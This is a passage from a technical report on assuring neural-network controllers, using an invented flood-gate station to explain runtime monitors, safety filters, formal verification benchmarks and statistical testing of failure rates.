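- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor ordered a stop within its 100 ms cycle.
- They simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more, and the monitor cut its speed several times, but it reached the end without a collision or a safety stop.

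The tests show that the switch works on real machines, but there were too few to estimate how often it fails. The researchers also concede that the attack was mild, because it only multiplied the network's output through a channel they had built for the purpose.

### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex architecture, the fallback controller stays in charge until a person re-enables the controller it replaced. That would be inconvenient at a gate, where the guard might act dozens of times a year. Phan and colleagues return control to the network automatically, but under a stricter condition than the one for taking it away. Their monitor can simulate the network for several steps and return control only if the fallback controller would not have to take over again in those steps. It can also wait until the system is well inside the recoverable set.

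Their design, called Neural Simplex, also retrains the network while the fallback controller is in charge. The software keeps asking the network what it would have done and penalises every command that would have left the recoverable set. Phan and colleagues ran the simulated rover from 10,000 random positions among 12 obstacles. The fallback controller took over in 456 of these runs, for a total of 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update to the network. They then tested the network on its own, without the safeguard, from 1,000 positions:

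| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Network gave an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Rover ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Rover reached its target | 865 | 970 |

Continuing the ordinary training for 3 million more steps helped less than retraining, presumably because retraining concentrates on situations the network handles badly. But the obstacles stayed in the same places, so these results are weak evidence of how the network would perform in unfamiliar surroundings. Retraining would also be far too slow for the invented station. At one step every 10 minutes, 70,974 steps amount to about 493 days with the fallback controller in charge.

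Some systems cannot tolerate sudden changes of controller. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives pacemakers as an example and blends the two controllers' commands with weights that change gradually. However, a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle into the tree.

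### Safety filters

A safety filter avoids the problem by searching for the safe command closest to the one the network requested. In the form Hobbs and colleagues describe, it solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

minimise (u − u_network)²

subject to dh/dt + k × h ≥ 0

Here u is the command that the system will carry out, u_network is the network's command, and h is the safety margin, which must stay at or above zero. The constraint limits how fast the margin may shrink. The smaller the margin, the slower it may shrink, and when it reaches zero it may not shrink at all. The constant k determines how early the filter intervenes. (Hobbs and colleagues allow a more general function of h in place of k × h.)

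The gate is a poor candidate for this method, since a command to start closing cannot usefully be altered a little. A pump is a better one. Suppose an invented basin must stay below 3.00 m, so h is 3.00 m minus the level. Inflow raises the level by 0.5 m per hour, and the pump lowers it by u. The constraint then becomes u ≥ 0.5 − k × h. With k = 0.5 per hour and a network that always requests 0.10 m per hour, the filter does the following:

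| Water level | Least pumping allowed | Command passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 0 m per hour | 0.10 m per hour |
| 2.60 m | 0.30 m per hour | 0.30 m per hour |
| 2.90 m | 0.45 m per hour | 0.45 m per hour |
| 3.00 m | 0.50 m per hour | 0.50 m per hour |

So the filter takes over gradually, whereas a Simplex switch would let the network pump too little until the last moment and then run the pump at full power. If the inflow varies, the constraint must hold for the largest possible inflow.

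The filter can only find a safe command if one exists. If the pump could lower the level by at most 0.40 m per hour, no command would satisfy the constraint once the level was above 2.80 m. Engineers therefore have to prove that the constraint can be met in every state the system may reach. Even then, Hobbs and colleagues recommend a fallback controller in case the filter's calculation fails.

### ASTM F3269 and the taxiing aircraft

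ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft first published in 2017, sets out a design based on the Simplex idea. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, explains that under the standard, designers must treat a network's output as untrustworthy even if its inputs are trustworthy. A conventional monitor, certified separately, either passes that output on or switches to a trusted fallback.

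The standard allows several fallbacks to be used together, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These can conflict, as the two guards at the flood gate do. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one experimental design responds to the most critical danger first, which may mean entering a no-fly zone to avoid a crash. An integrated design could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both the crash and the no-fly zone, but it costs much more to develop.

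*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins in which a neural network taxied an aircraft. The design followed the 2017 standard and used several kinds of monitor. Cofer reports that this design kept the system safe despite defects in the network.

He and Schumann, of NASA's Ames Research Center, studied a similar task in a flight simulator. A network used pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft was from the runway's centreline and which way it was pointing, and a simple controller did the steering. They had two versions of the network. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. Their monitor selects whichever version performed better in simulations of similar situations, and uses the fallback only if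 neither is good enough. This reduces interruptions, but the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it has to infer from the system's own signals which network is more reliable.

### What the monitor may take from the network

Designers normally keep all network outputs out of the monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is stricter than necessary and makes safeguards too cautious. It starts from Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a conventional lidar program brakes a car for obstacles the network has missed. That program has no lane information, so it may also stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

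Synergistic Simplex lets the program use the network's lane detection. The original guarantee covers cases where only obstacle detection fails. Bansal and colleagues prove that it still holds as long as neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other. They also prove that the program must not use anything that the network's obstacle detection depends on, because one fault could then disable both. For the flood gate, this means that the guard must not use the water level from a learned noise filter that also feeds the forecaster. If that filter read too low, the same error would spoil the forecast and delay the guard.

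The researchers made the network miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design 10 times per scenario in a driving simulator.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 runs | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 runs | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car stopped safely under both safeguards but never finished the route. In a separate simulator, the safeguard alerted the route planner to the obstacle so it could replan before the car had to brake. The car then finished 29 of 39 runs.

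The improvement is large, but the two functions may not be independent. A single network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar inputs, so a fault in its shared parts could affect both. When both functions fail, Synergistic Simplex is less safe than Perception Simplex, according to the researchers' own formulas. If every fault had a 50% chance of spreading to the next component, the car's planner would fail in 50% of such cases with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no safeguard. The proof also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors.

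### Google's data centres

Google was among the first companies to let neural networks control industrial equipment directly under safeguards of this kind. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), from its subsidiary DeepMind, describes a system that adjusted the cooling of several data centres. Every five minutes, the networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software selected the best combination that satisfied the safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had little confidence. The data centre's local control system checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators could leave automatic mode at any time, which returned control to the conventional cooling rules.

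DeepMind reported energy savings of about 12% at first and about 30% after some months. It had restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. A later project applied a similar approach to commercial buildings, and *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two sites.

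In these systems, the conventional rules had already cooled the buildings reliably, so switching to them unnecessarily wasted only some energy. The flood gate lacks this advantage. A good record in data centres is therefore weak evidence for systems whose fallback controller can itself cause serious harm.

### Shared sensors

All these designs are vulnerable if the monitor and the network use the same instruments. If the station's only gauge sticks at 1.50 m, the forecaster, the guard and the fallback controller all receive 1.50 m, and the gate stays open. The proofs do not cover this case, because Phan and colleagues assume the controllers have access to the system's full state, and Bansal and colleagues assume no sensor fails. On the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, the hypervisor separated the software, but the network and the monitor used the same three lidar distances.

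The obvious remedy is to add a second gauge and have the guard act on the higher reading. Suppose each gauge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading too low in a storm. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 1 storm in a million. But if 5% of each gauge's failures came from a shared cause, such as a power cut or debris, both would fail in about 1 storm in 20,000. The second gauge should therefore work on a different principle, stand in a different place and have its own power supply.

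The guard also needs a rule for when it has no trustworthy reading. Auto GCAS does not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a false reading could make it fly the aircraft into the ground. The gate's guard can instead use a worst-case estimate, adding 0.5 m per hour to the last trusted level. If that level was 1.50 m, the guard would start closing the gate an hour later. This could close the gate needlessly, but a broken cable would not leave it open indefinitely.

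### Needless interventions

An overcautious safeguard can also become unsafe, because people turn it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false intervention would probably be enough to make pilots turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds in which recovery was still possible.

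Closing the gate cannot be left to the last moment in the same way, because the fastest rise is only a worst-case assumption and a missed closure costs 50 times as much as a needless one. But operators could also lose patience with a guard that closes the gate 40 times a year for one or two floods. Separate thresholds for closing and reopening prevent rapid switching, but reducing the number of closures requires a faster gate or better evidence about how fast the water can rise.

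### When no fallback is safe

A fallback controller can sometimes keep a system safe without stopping it. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can circle in clear airspace, which Hobbs and colleagues count as a valid fallback. Fallback is more difficult for an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. As Phan and colleagues point out, it can stop the pump but cannot remove insulin already in the body. Its monitor must therefore act before the pump delivers an excessive dose.

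When the river is high, there can be no safe command for the gate. Suppose the sea is at 3.20 m and the water behind the gate is at 2.90 m, rising by 0.2 m per hour. The town floods immediately if the gate opens and in half an hour if it stays shut.

The station can avoid this situation only by acting much earlier. If the gate has to stay shut for 6 hours, the river raises the water level behind it by up to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 m, so the gate must start closing at 3.00 − 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.80 m instead of 2.00 m. A fixed guard at 0.80 m might close the gate on almost every tide, and the station can only forecast how long the surge will last and therefore how long the gate must stay shut. On such days, the guard alone cannot protect the town from a bad forecast. Pumps that removed the river water as fast as it arrived would bring the threshold back to 2.00 m.

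## Formal verification of the network and the closed loop

On days when the guards cannot fully protect the town, its safety depends partly on the network's forecasts. Engineers can test the network on thousands of storms, but each test covers only one set of readings. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range, including untested inputs.

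### Properties that engineers can state

Most verification tools accept only properties of the form "if the inputs lie in one set, the output lies in another." For the invented station, engineers might specify that if the water level is between 0 and 2.00 m, and wind and pressure are within their recorded ranges, the forecast peak is never below the current level or more than 3.0 m above it. Ordinary code can enforce the same limits during operation, but a proof establishes in advance that the network will never violate them.

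Engineers can also require monotonicity, which means that raising an input never moves the output in the wrong direction. For instance, more onshore wind must not lower the forecast surge, all else being equal. A network might have learned from records of a closed gate to predict 2.50 m for severe gales. This check could expose the fault if the network still predicted higher peaks for moderate gales. The tool has to compare two copies of the network whose readings differ only in the wind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard format for such checks could not describe several runs of the same network until its second version appeared that year.

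Stability means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Engineers might require that if every water reading shifts by at most 0.01 m, the forecast shifts by at most 0.05 m. They cannot require that small shifts never change the command, because a small shift can always move a forecast from just above the closing threshold of 2.59 m to just below it.

### Why nobody can prove the forecast correct

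To prove that every forecast is correct, a tool would need a formula for the true peak. No such formula exists, and the same readings can precede a peak of either 2.60 m or 3.40 m.

Engineers can, however, prove that a network stays close to something they can write down. One set of checks in the 2026 competition tested whether the output of a network for taxiing aircraft stayed within a stated margin of a simple linear model. The best tools proved this in 59 of 60 cases and found a violation in the other. Such a proof is useful only if the simple model is good enough, which engineers have to establish from measurements.

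### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ for the wind and x₂ for the water level, both scaled to convenient numbers. Its units use ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − 0.5 × h₂

The wind input lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and the level input between 0.5 and 0.7. The engineers want to prove that y is always at least 1.10.

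The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each unit in turn:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, so h₁ does too.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so h₂ does too.
3. y is at least 1.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05 and at most 1.7 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.65.

The lower bound of 1.05 is too low to prove the property. But the calculation combined the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.8, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.0, and no single input can have both values.

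A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive throughout the range, ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the network simplifies to:

y = (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5 × (x₁ − x₂) = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

The smallest value is now 0.5 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.15 and the largest is 1.55, so y is always at least 1.10. The formula also proves monotonicity, because more wind always raises y, and stability, because shifting both inputs by at most 0.01 changes y by at most 0.02.

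Both methods are forms of bound propagation, which calculates limits on the network's values layer by layer. Neither can prove a false property, because the calculated range always contains the true one. Interval arithmetic is faster but more likely to fail to prove a true property.

### Case splitting and solvers

The formula was exact only because no unit changed between zero and a positive value within the range. Suppose the level input can go up to 0.9. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.5, so h₂ is zero for some inputs and positive for others. Bound propagation can replace the ReLU function with a straight line that is never below it. This gives a lower bound of 1.13 for y, although the true minimum is still 1.15. To prove that y is at least 1.14, the engineers need a more precise method.

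Case splitting considers the two possibilities separately:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, which is at least 1.15.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.30.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the property holds. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 20 undecided units can produce up to about a million. Tools therefore split only where the limits are too loose, and use bound propagation to dismiss many cases at once. They can also split the input ranges. Halving both ranges in the original example produces four parts. Interval arithmetic gives these parts lower limits of 1.10, 1.15, 1.25 and 1.30, which are just enough to prove the original property.

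Solver-based methods search for an input that violates the property. They describe the network as a list of equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each undecided unit, and add the opposite of the property, such as "y is below 1.14". A general-purpose solver then looks for an input that satisfies the whole list. The property holds if the solver shows that no such input exists, and any input it finds is a counterexample for the engineers to examine.

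Fink and colleagues explain that bound propagation becomes too imprecise for large networks and that solvers face too many combinations, so the leading tools combine both with a fast search for counterexamples. In the 2026 competition, a deliberately simple tool that used only the search and bound propagation solved 46% of the 3,373 main checks, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94%, which gives an idea of how much the combination helps.

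### What the tools could prove in 2026

The competition grew from 16 main sets of checks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 a year later. The table shows the winner's results on four of them. Parameters are the weights and constants set in training.

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
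|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft to turn (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorts small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The networks for aircraft parts are the most similar to a flood forecaster, because they turn a series of sensor readings into one predicted number. Seven tools solved all 62 checks, which included monotonicity and stability, so a small forecaster for the gate could probably be verified too. But most of these properties applied only near individual recorded inputs. For example, the stability checks changed 2 to 16 input values by 5% to 40%. Such proofs around every past storm would still not cover a storm from a new direction.

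The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the checks on it change only one pixel of one photograph. The winner solved only 38 of 60 checks on a set of smaller image networks, even though their training was meant to make them easier to verify. The organisers had deliberately included cases that α,β-CROWN could not solve in 1,000 seconds.

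Tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Another tool gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had produced it in two months with an AI programming assistant. That is encouraging but doesn't show that Vibecheck is free of errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. For a flood gate, engineers should confirm an important proof with a second, independently written tool. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to make each tool write out its proof so that another program can check it.

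### From one output to the closed loop

These checks concern a single output. To verify the closed loop, engineers calculate reachable sets. They start with all the states the system might start in, calculate a set that contains every state it could reach one step later, and repeat. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated, so tools calculate simpler sets that are slightly too large. The excess can grow with every step. Suppose a network controls a reversible pump in an invented basin and has learned to halve the distance between the water level and 2.00 m every hour:

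new level = level − 0.5 × (level − 2.00 m)

The basin starts somewhere between 2.40 and 2.60 m and must stay below 3.00 m.

| Time | True range | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.40–2.60 m | 2.40–2.60 m |
| 1 hour | 2.20–2.30 m | 2.10–2.40 m |
| 2 hours | 2.10–2.15 m | 1.90–2.35 m |
| 6 hours | about 2.01 m | 0.87–3.15 m |

Every hour, the true range halves while the calculated range grows by half. After six hours, the calculated range extends above 3.00 m, so the method cannot rule out a flood that cannot happen. As in the tiny network, this is because interval arithmetic combines values that cannot occur together, in this case the highest level and the weak pumping that belongs to the lowest level.

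Tracking the relation between level and pumping gives an exact result in this example because the new level is half the old one plus 1.00 m. Real networks and real water systems are nonlinear, so some excess remains at each step. Tools can reduce it by dividing the starting range into smaller parts and analysing each one, which takes more computing.

### Closed-loop results

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four verification tools on 12 simulated systems controlled by neural networks. None of the networks has more than about a thousand units or five hidden layers. The table gives the time three of the tools needed for a proof on the same hardware.

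| System | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Drone reaching a set height | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | not proved | no result reported | not proved |

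For the drone, CROWN-Reach divided the starting range into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting range one hundredth as wide. In the docking task, simulations looked stable, but the reachable sets grew until they were useless, and JuliaReach had to halve the range of starting speeds to obtain a proof. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the safety limit, in which the permitted speed depends nonlinearly on the distance.

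They attribute the difficulty of another task, balancing a pole on a cart, to its frequent control steps. The task runs for 500 steps, and CORA completed a proof only after reducing the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. A day at the invented station has only 144 steps, but a model of the sea has far more variables than the pole and cart.

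The robot's second network had the same structure as the first but was trained on whole ranges of inputs instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster. Engineers who want a proof should therefore plan for it before they train the network.

The competition used the same 12 systems and hardware as in 2025. The tools proved and failed to prove essentially the same cases, although JuliaReach became faster.

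Reachable sets also cover only a limited time. For a guarantee without a time limit, engineers can look for a set of safe conditions that the system never leaves, like the recoverable set of a fallback controller, but with the network controlling the system. A tool then needs to check only one step from every condition in the set. The verification competition included 12 such checks for systems with two to six variables, and the best tools proved six and found violations in the other six. Fink and colleagues consider constructing such sets for large networks an open research problem.

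### Proofs and violations in ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks show how much verification of single outputs has improved. Researchers check the 45 networks, which have 300 units each, against ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. When researchers first ran them, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

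A quarter of the checks failed, though this may be partly because the properties themselves are flawed, since the official tables also violate several of them. The 139 proofs don't establish that aircraft using the networks will stay apart, because that depends on many advisories in a row. Bak and Tran found the closed loop unsafe.

The closed-loop competition includes VerticalCAS, a related system that advises climbs and descents. In each test, an aircraft starts about 130 feet above another, descending towards it, and the vertical distance between them must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The tools assume that the pilot responds to each advisory with either the middle or the least helpful of the permitted accelerations.

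| Descent at the start | Middle response | Least helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | proved | proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | proved | violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | violated | violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | violated | violated |

Each result took less than half a second. No advisory could have prevented the violations in the last row, so they do not reveal a fault in the networks. By the benchmark's equations, an aircraft that starts 133 feet above the other and descends at 28.5 feet per second will be only 97 feet above it two seconds later, even if the pilot immediately pulls up with the largest permitted acceleration. Engineers should check whether any controller could have avoided a violation before attributing it to a network.

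### Filters with memory

Unlike the networks in the closed-loop competition, learned filters such as KalmanNet carry memory from one step to the next, and Fink and colleagues describe such recurrent networks as significantly harder to verify.

One reason is that the filter's memory becomes part of the system's state. If a filter stores 50 numbers, the reachable set has to cover the water level and all 50 of them. Engineers also have to choose the range of values the memory may start with. A narrow range might exclude values left by an unusual storm, while a wide range includes combinations that no series of readings could produce, and one of these may violate the property.

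Alternatively, engineers can copy the network once for every step and analyse the copies as a single network. A filter with 100 units becomes a network with 3,600 units over six hours of readings. KalmanNet adds another complication because it multiplies the gain by the difference between the reading and the prediction. Both the gain and the difference are uncertain, so a linear function can't describe their product exactly, even if every ReLU unit is settled.

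Designers can avoid part of the problem by limiting the network's effect on the estimate. If a line of ordinary code keeps the gain for a single water level between 0 and 1, the corrected level always lies between the prediction and the reading. This follows from the correction formula, whatever the network's memory contains, so engineers can prove it without analyzing the network. The proof doesn't show that the gain is a good one.

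### Verification at CERN

Engineers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, have begun to apply these methods to both industrial equipment and accelerators. Fink and colleagues mention first steps towards verifying a network that estimates parameters of radiation monitors. They also describe an ongoing study of a network meant to align crystal collimators, which help remove stray particles from the beam of the Large Hadron Collider.

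The most detailed example is a network that copies an optimiser for a cooling tower. The engineers wanted to know whether the network could ever select a fan speed within a certain range. Verification tools prove statements about all inputs, so the engineers asked the tool to prove that the fan speed always lies outside that range. They wanted a counterexample, an input for which the network selects a speed within the range. The property concerns a single command and does not establish how the tower's temperature will change over time.

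Much of the difficulty in formal verification comes before any tool runs. A safety engineer defines the hazard, a control engineer turns it into a requirement such as "the temperature must never go above 60°C", and a specialist in formal methods translates that into logic. They use different terms and commonly misunderstand each other, so they often have to repeat the process several times.

### Weather-scale models

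Neither competition includes a weather or surge model. The closest in size is the image network with 138 million parameters, which takes about 150,000 numbers as input. Flo, the Norwegian surge model, takes several values at each of its roughly 436,000 grid points and runs six times for a 6-hour forecast. If the calculated ranges are too wide, the excess could grow with each run, as it did in the basin.

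The results on images suggest that a feasible proof might show that, for one particular storm, tiny errors in the wind field change the forecast at one harbour by less than 0.10 m. This would be useful for that storm but would not show how the model behaves in others. The competitions are therefore much better evidence that proofs are feasible for small local forecasters than for models of this size.

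Engineers can verify a system that uses a weather model without including the model in the proof. They treat its wind forecast as an input that may take any value in a stated range, then prove that a property of the local network and the control logic holds for all of those values. The guarantee applies to any weather model whose forecasts stay within the range.

### What can separate a proof from a safe gate

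Even a valid proof may not apply to the program that runs at the station. The verification tool analyses a file that describes the network, while the station's software also converts units, scales the readings and passes on the result. If the software supplies centimetres to a network that takes metres, the proof is worthless. Researchers also sometimes change the network to suit the tools. One set of checks in the 2026 competition concerns database software that switches between several small networks. The tools could not conveniently handle the switching, so the researchers trained one large network to replace the small ones. A proof about the large network does not apply to the small ones. The same problem would arise at a flood gate that used a router to switch between networks. Engineers can check the program itself with general software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC, which *Neural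 Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists among the existing tools for networks.

Rounding causes a smaller discrepancy. Many tools model the network in exact arithmetic, but a processor rounds after almost every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the sums. The tiny network's exact minimum is 1.15, yet a processor might return 1.1499999. The organisers of the 2026 competition had to make special rules for counterexamples that depended on differences of up to 0.0001. At the gate, engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property than they need, with a margin of perhaps 0.01 m. If they store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, the differences can be larger, and they should verify the network in that form.

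The property may also fail to express what the engineers want. A network that forecast a peak of 2.50 m in all weather would satisfy the three properties proposed for the station, since its forecast would stay within the bounds, never fall when the wind increased, and be stable. But it would never close the gate, because 2.50 m is below the closing threshold. A property can also be too strict. VerticalCAS fails its test if the vertical distance drops to 100 feet or less, even though the two aircraft are still at least 15 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation. Engineers can look for such mistakes by testing the properties on deliberately bad networks, which should fail, and on past storms that the station handled well.

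Every closed-loop proof assumes something about the world. Three tools proved that a network swings a pendulum into the required range, assuming the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, modelled the updates as continuous and found that the same network failed. In another set of checks, researchers replaced the equations of a drone's flight with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the equations. A proof for the flood gate would rest on the same assumptions about the sea, the gate and the gauge as the guard does. Engineers can program the runtime monitor to signal when a reading leaves the range the proof covers.

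## Testing on past, simulated and live conditions

Engineers have to test both the accuracy of the forecasts and the assumptions behind a closed-loop proof. But floods are rare, so a test can run for years without including one.

### How many trials a claim needs

Let p be the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it is needed. If outcomes on different occasions are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

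Engineers who want to claim that p is below some limit need a failure-free record that a system at the limit would be unlikely to produce. For 95% confidence, such a system must have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small

| Claimed limit for p | Failure-free demands needed | Years, at one demand in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 290 |
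| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 300,000 |

The Maeslant barrier has to close roughly once in ten years, and its software was allowed to fail to close it at most once in 10,000 demands. If the software failed once during the test, the number of test demands needed to show that it meets this limit would rise to about 47,000.

The invented station has an easier task. Suppose one tide a year would flood the town if the gate stayed open, and the town accepts one missed flood in ten years. The limit for p is then 1 in 10, but showing that the station meets it still takes 29 years without a missed flood. The station's 52,600 forecasts a year don't shorten this, because nearly all of them cover weather in which the gate can safely stay open.

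### 9,000 years of simulated weather

KNMI, the Dutch weather institute, has a much longer record, made from simulated weather. Every month, ECMWF starts a set of slightly different forecasts and runs each for seven months. After the first month, the forecasts differ so much that each contains its own storms. Van den Brink and de Goederen (2017), in *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier*, discarded that first month and joined the remaining six-month pieces in pairs. They fed the winds and pressures into a surge model, which gave 6,282 years of water levels in roughly the present climate. Kindermann (2026), in *Storm surge and wave forecasting for the North Sea from meteorological characteristics*, puts the current version at about 9,000 years.

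If a demand occurs once every ten years, 9,000 years contain about 900 demands. If a system handled all of them without a failure, engineers could claim a failure probability below 0.33%, or about 1 in 300. To claim 1 in 10,000, they would need a failure-free record 33 times as long.

Engineers can't use the same storms for training and testing. Kindermann's group is training a surge network on this set, with a typical error of 15 to 20 cm so far. If a network trained on 6,000 of the years, the other 3,000 would contain about 300 demands and support a claim no stronger than 1%. The test storms would also come from the same surge model as the training storms, so they couldn't reveal errors that the network had copied from it. Kindermann plans to evaluate the network against measured water levels, which can reveal such errors.

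The claim also holds only if the simulation is accurate. De Valk and van den Brink (2025), in *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data*, warn that systematic model errors can easily outweigh the benefit of more years of data. They had to multiply the simulated wind stress (the drag of the wind on the water) by 1.1. To estimate extreme water levels, they use the simulation only for the shape of the curve, which describes how quickly levels become rarer as they get higher. They take the curve's position and scale from tide gauge measurements.

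That correction works for the heights used in designing a dyke, but it is less suitable for testing a forecaster, which has to get the relation between wind and water right. If engineers raised the water levels in a simulated storm but left the wind unchanged, they would be testing the network on a sea that responds too strongly to wind. It would be better to rerun the surge model with stronger wind stress, as de Valk and van den Brink did with an increase of 10%, and test the forecaster on both the original and the new run.

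### Replaying past storms

The easiest test is to run the new system on records of past storms as if they were happening now. Engineers have to keep those storms entirely out of the training data. If they pick test hours at random instead, the network may train on the readings from 14:00 and 14:20 and then be tested on those from 14:10, a test it can pass by interpolating. A two-day storm produces 288 sets of readings at the station, so random selection would leave part of almost every storm in the training data.

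Holding out whole winters is safer still, because storms come in groups. Three reached the Dutch coast within five days in February 2022, as Bakker, Rovers and Mooyaart (2025) note in *Storm Surge Clusters, Multi-Peak Storms*. Kristensen and colleagues went further and reserved 13 complete years to evaluate Flo.

The replay should also use the weather forecasts issued at the time, errors included, rather than a later reconstruction of the wind. Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues did this with their sixteen years of archived forecasts. Their test was informative because it concerned the 1.70 m water level at which maintenance crews at the Maeslant barrier have to stop work. The water reaches that level much more often than 3.00 m, the level for closing the barrier, for which sixteen years would provide only one or two cases to test.

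Replaying records of real storms can reveal late commands, needless closures and forecasts that underestimate peaks. It cannot test the system on a storm that never occurred, or show how the water would have responded if the new system had moved the gate at a different time.

For the invented station, engineers could hold out data from ten winters containing ten floods. The system would pass if every command to close came at least two hours before the water reached 3.00 m and the gate closed no more than 8 times a year on average. Because ten successes support only a miss rate below 26%, this test can't confirm that a forecaster is good, although it can reject a bad one.

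### Simulating rare storms

Simulation can supply storms that are missing from the historical record. It can also calculate the water levels on both sides of a closed gate, so each command affects the readings that follow. Bakker and colleagues simulated 524,000 storms at the Maeslant barrier, about as many as would occur in 100,000 years. For each storm, they drew the surge's height, duration and timing relative to the tide, as well as the river's flow, from statistical distributions.

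Most simulated storms are harmless, which wastes computing time. Importance sampling includes dangerous storms more often than they occur in nature, then reduces their weight in the result:

weight = share of such storms in nature / their share in the simulation

Suppose severe storms make up 1 in 1,000 storms in nature but half of 1,000 simulated ones. In importance sampling, each simulated severe storm then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the gate closes too late in 50 of the 500 severe storms and in none of the others, the estimated failure probability per storm is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001. Without importance sampling, engineers would need an average of 10,000 runs to see one such failure.

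If the storm model is wrong, this estimate will be wrong. If 1 in 200 storms is severe, the risk is five times as high as estimated. If the model contains no storms from the south-east, weighting the results cannot account for them. Engineers can also be wrong about which storms are dangerous. The 500 ordinary storms without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% in such storms, which is 60 times the estimate for all storms.

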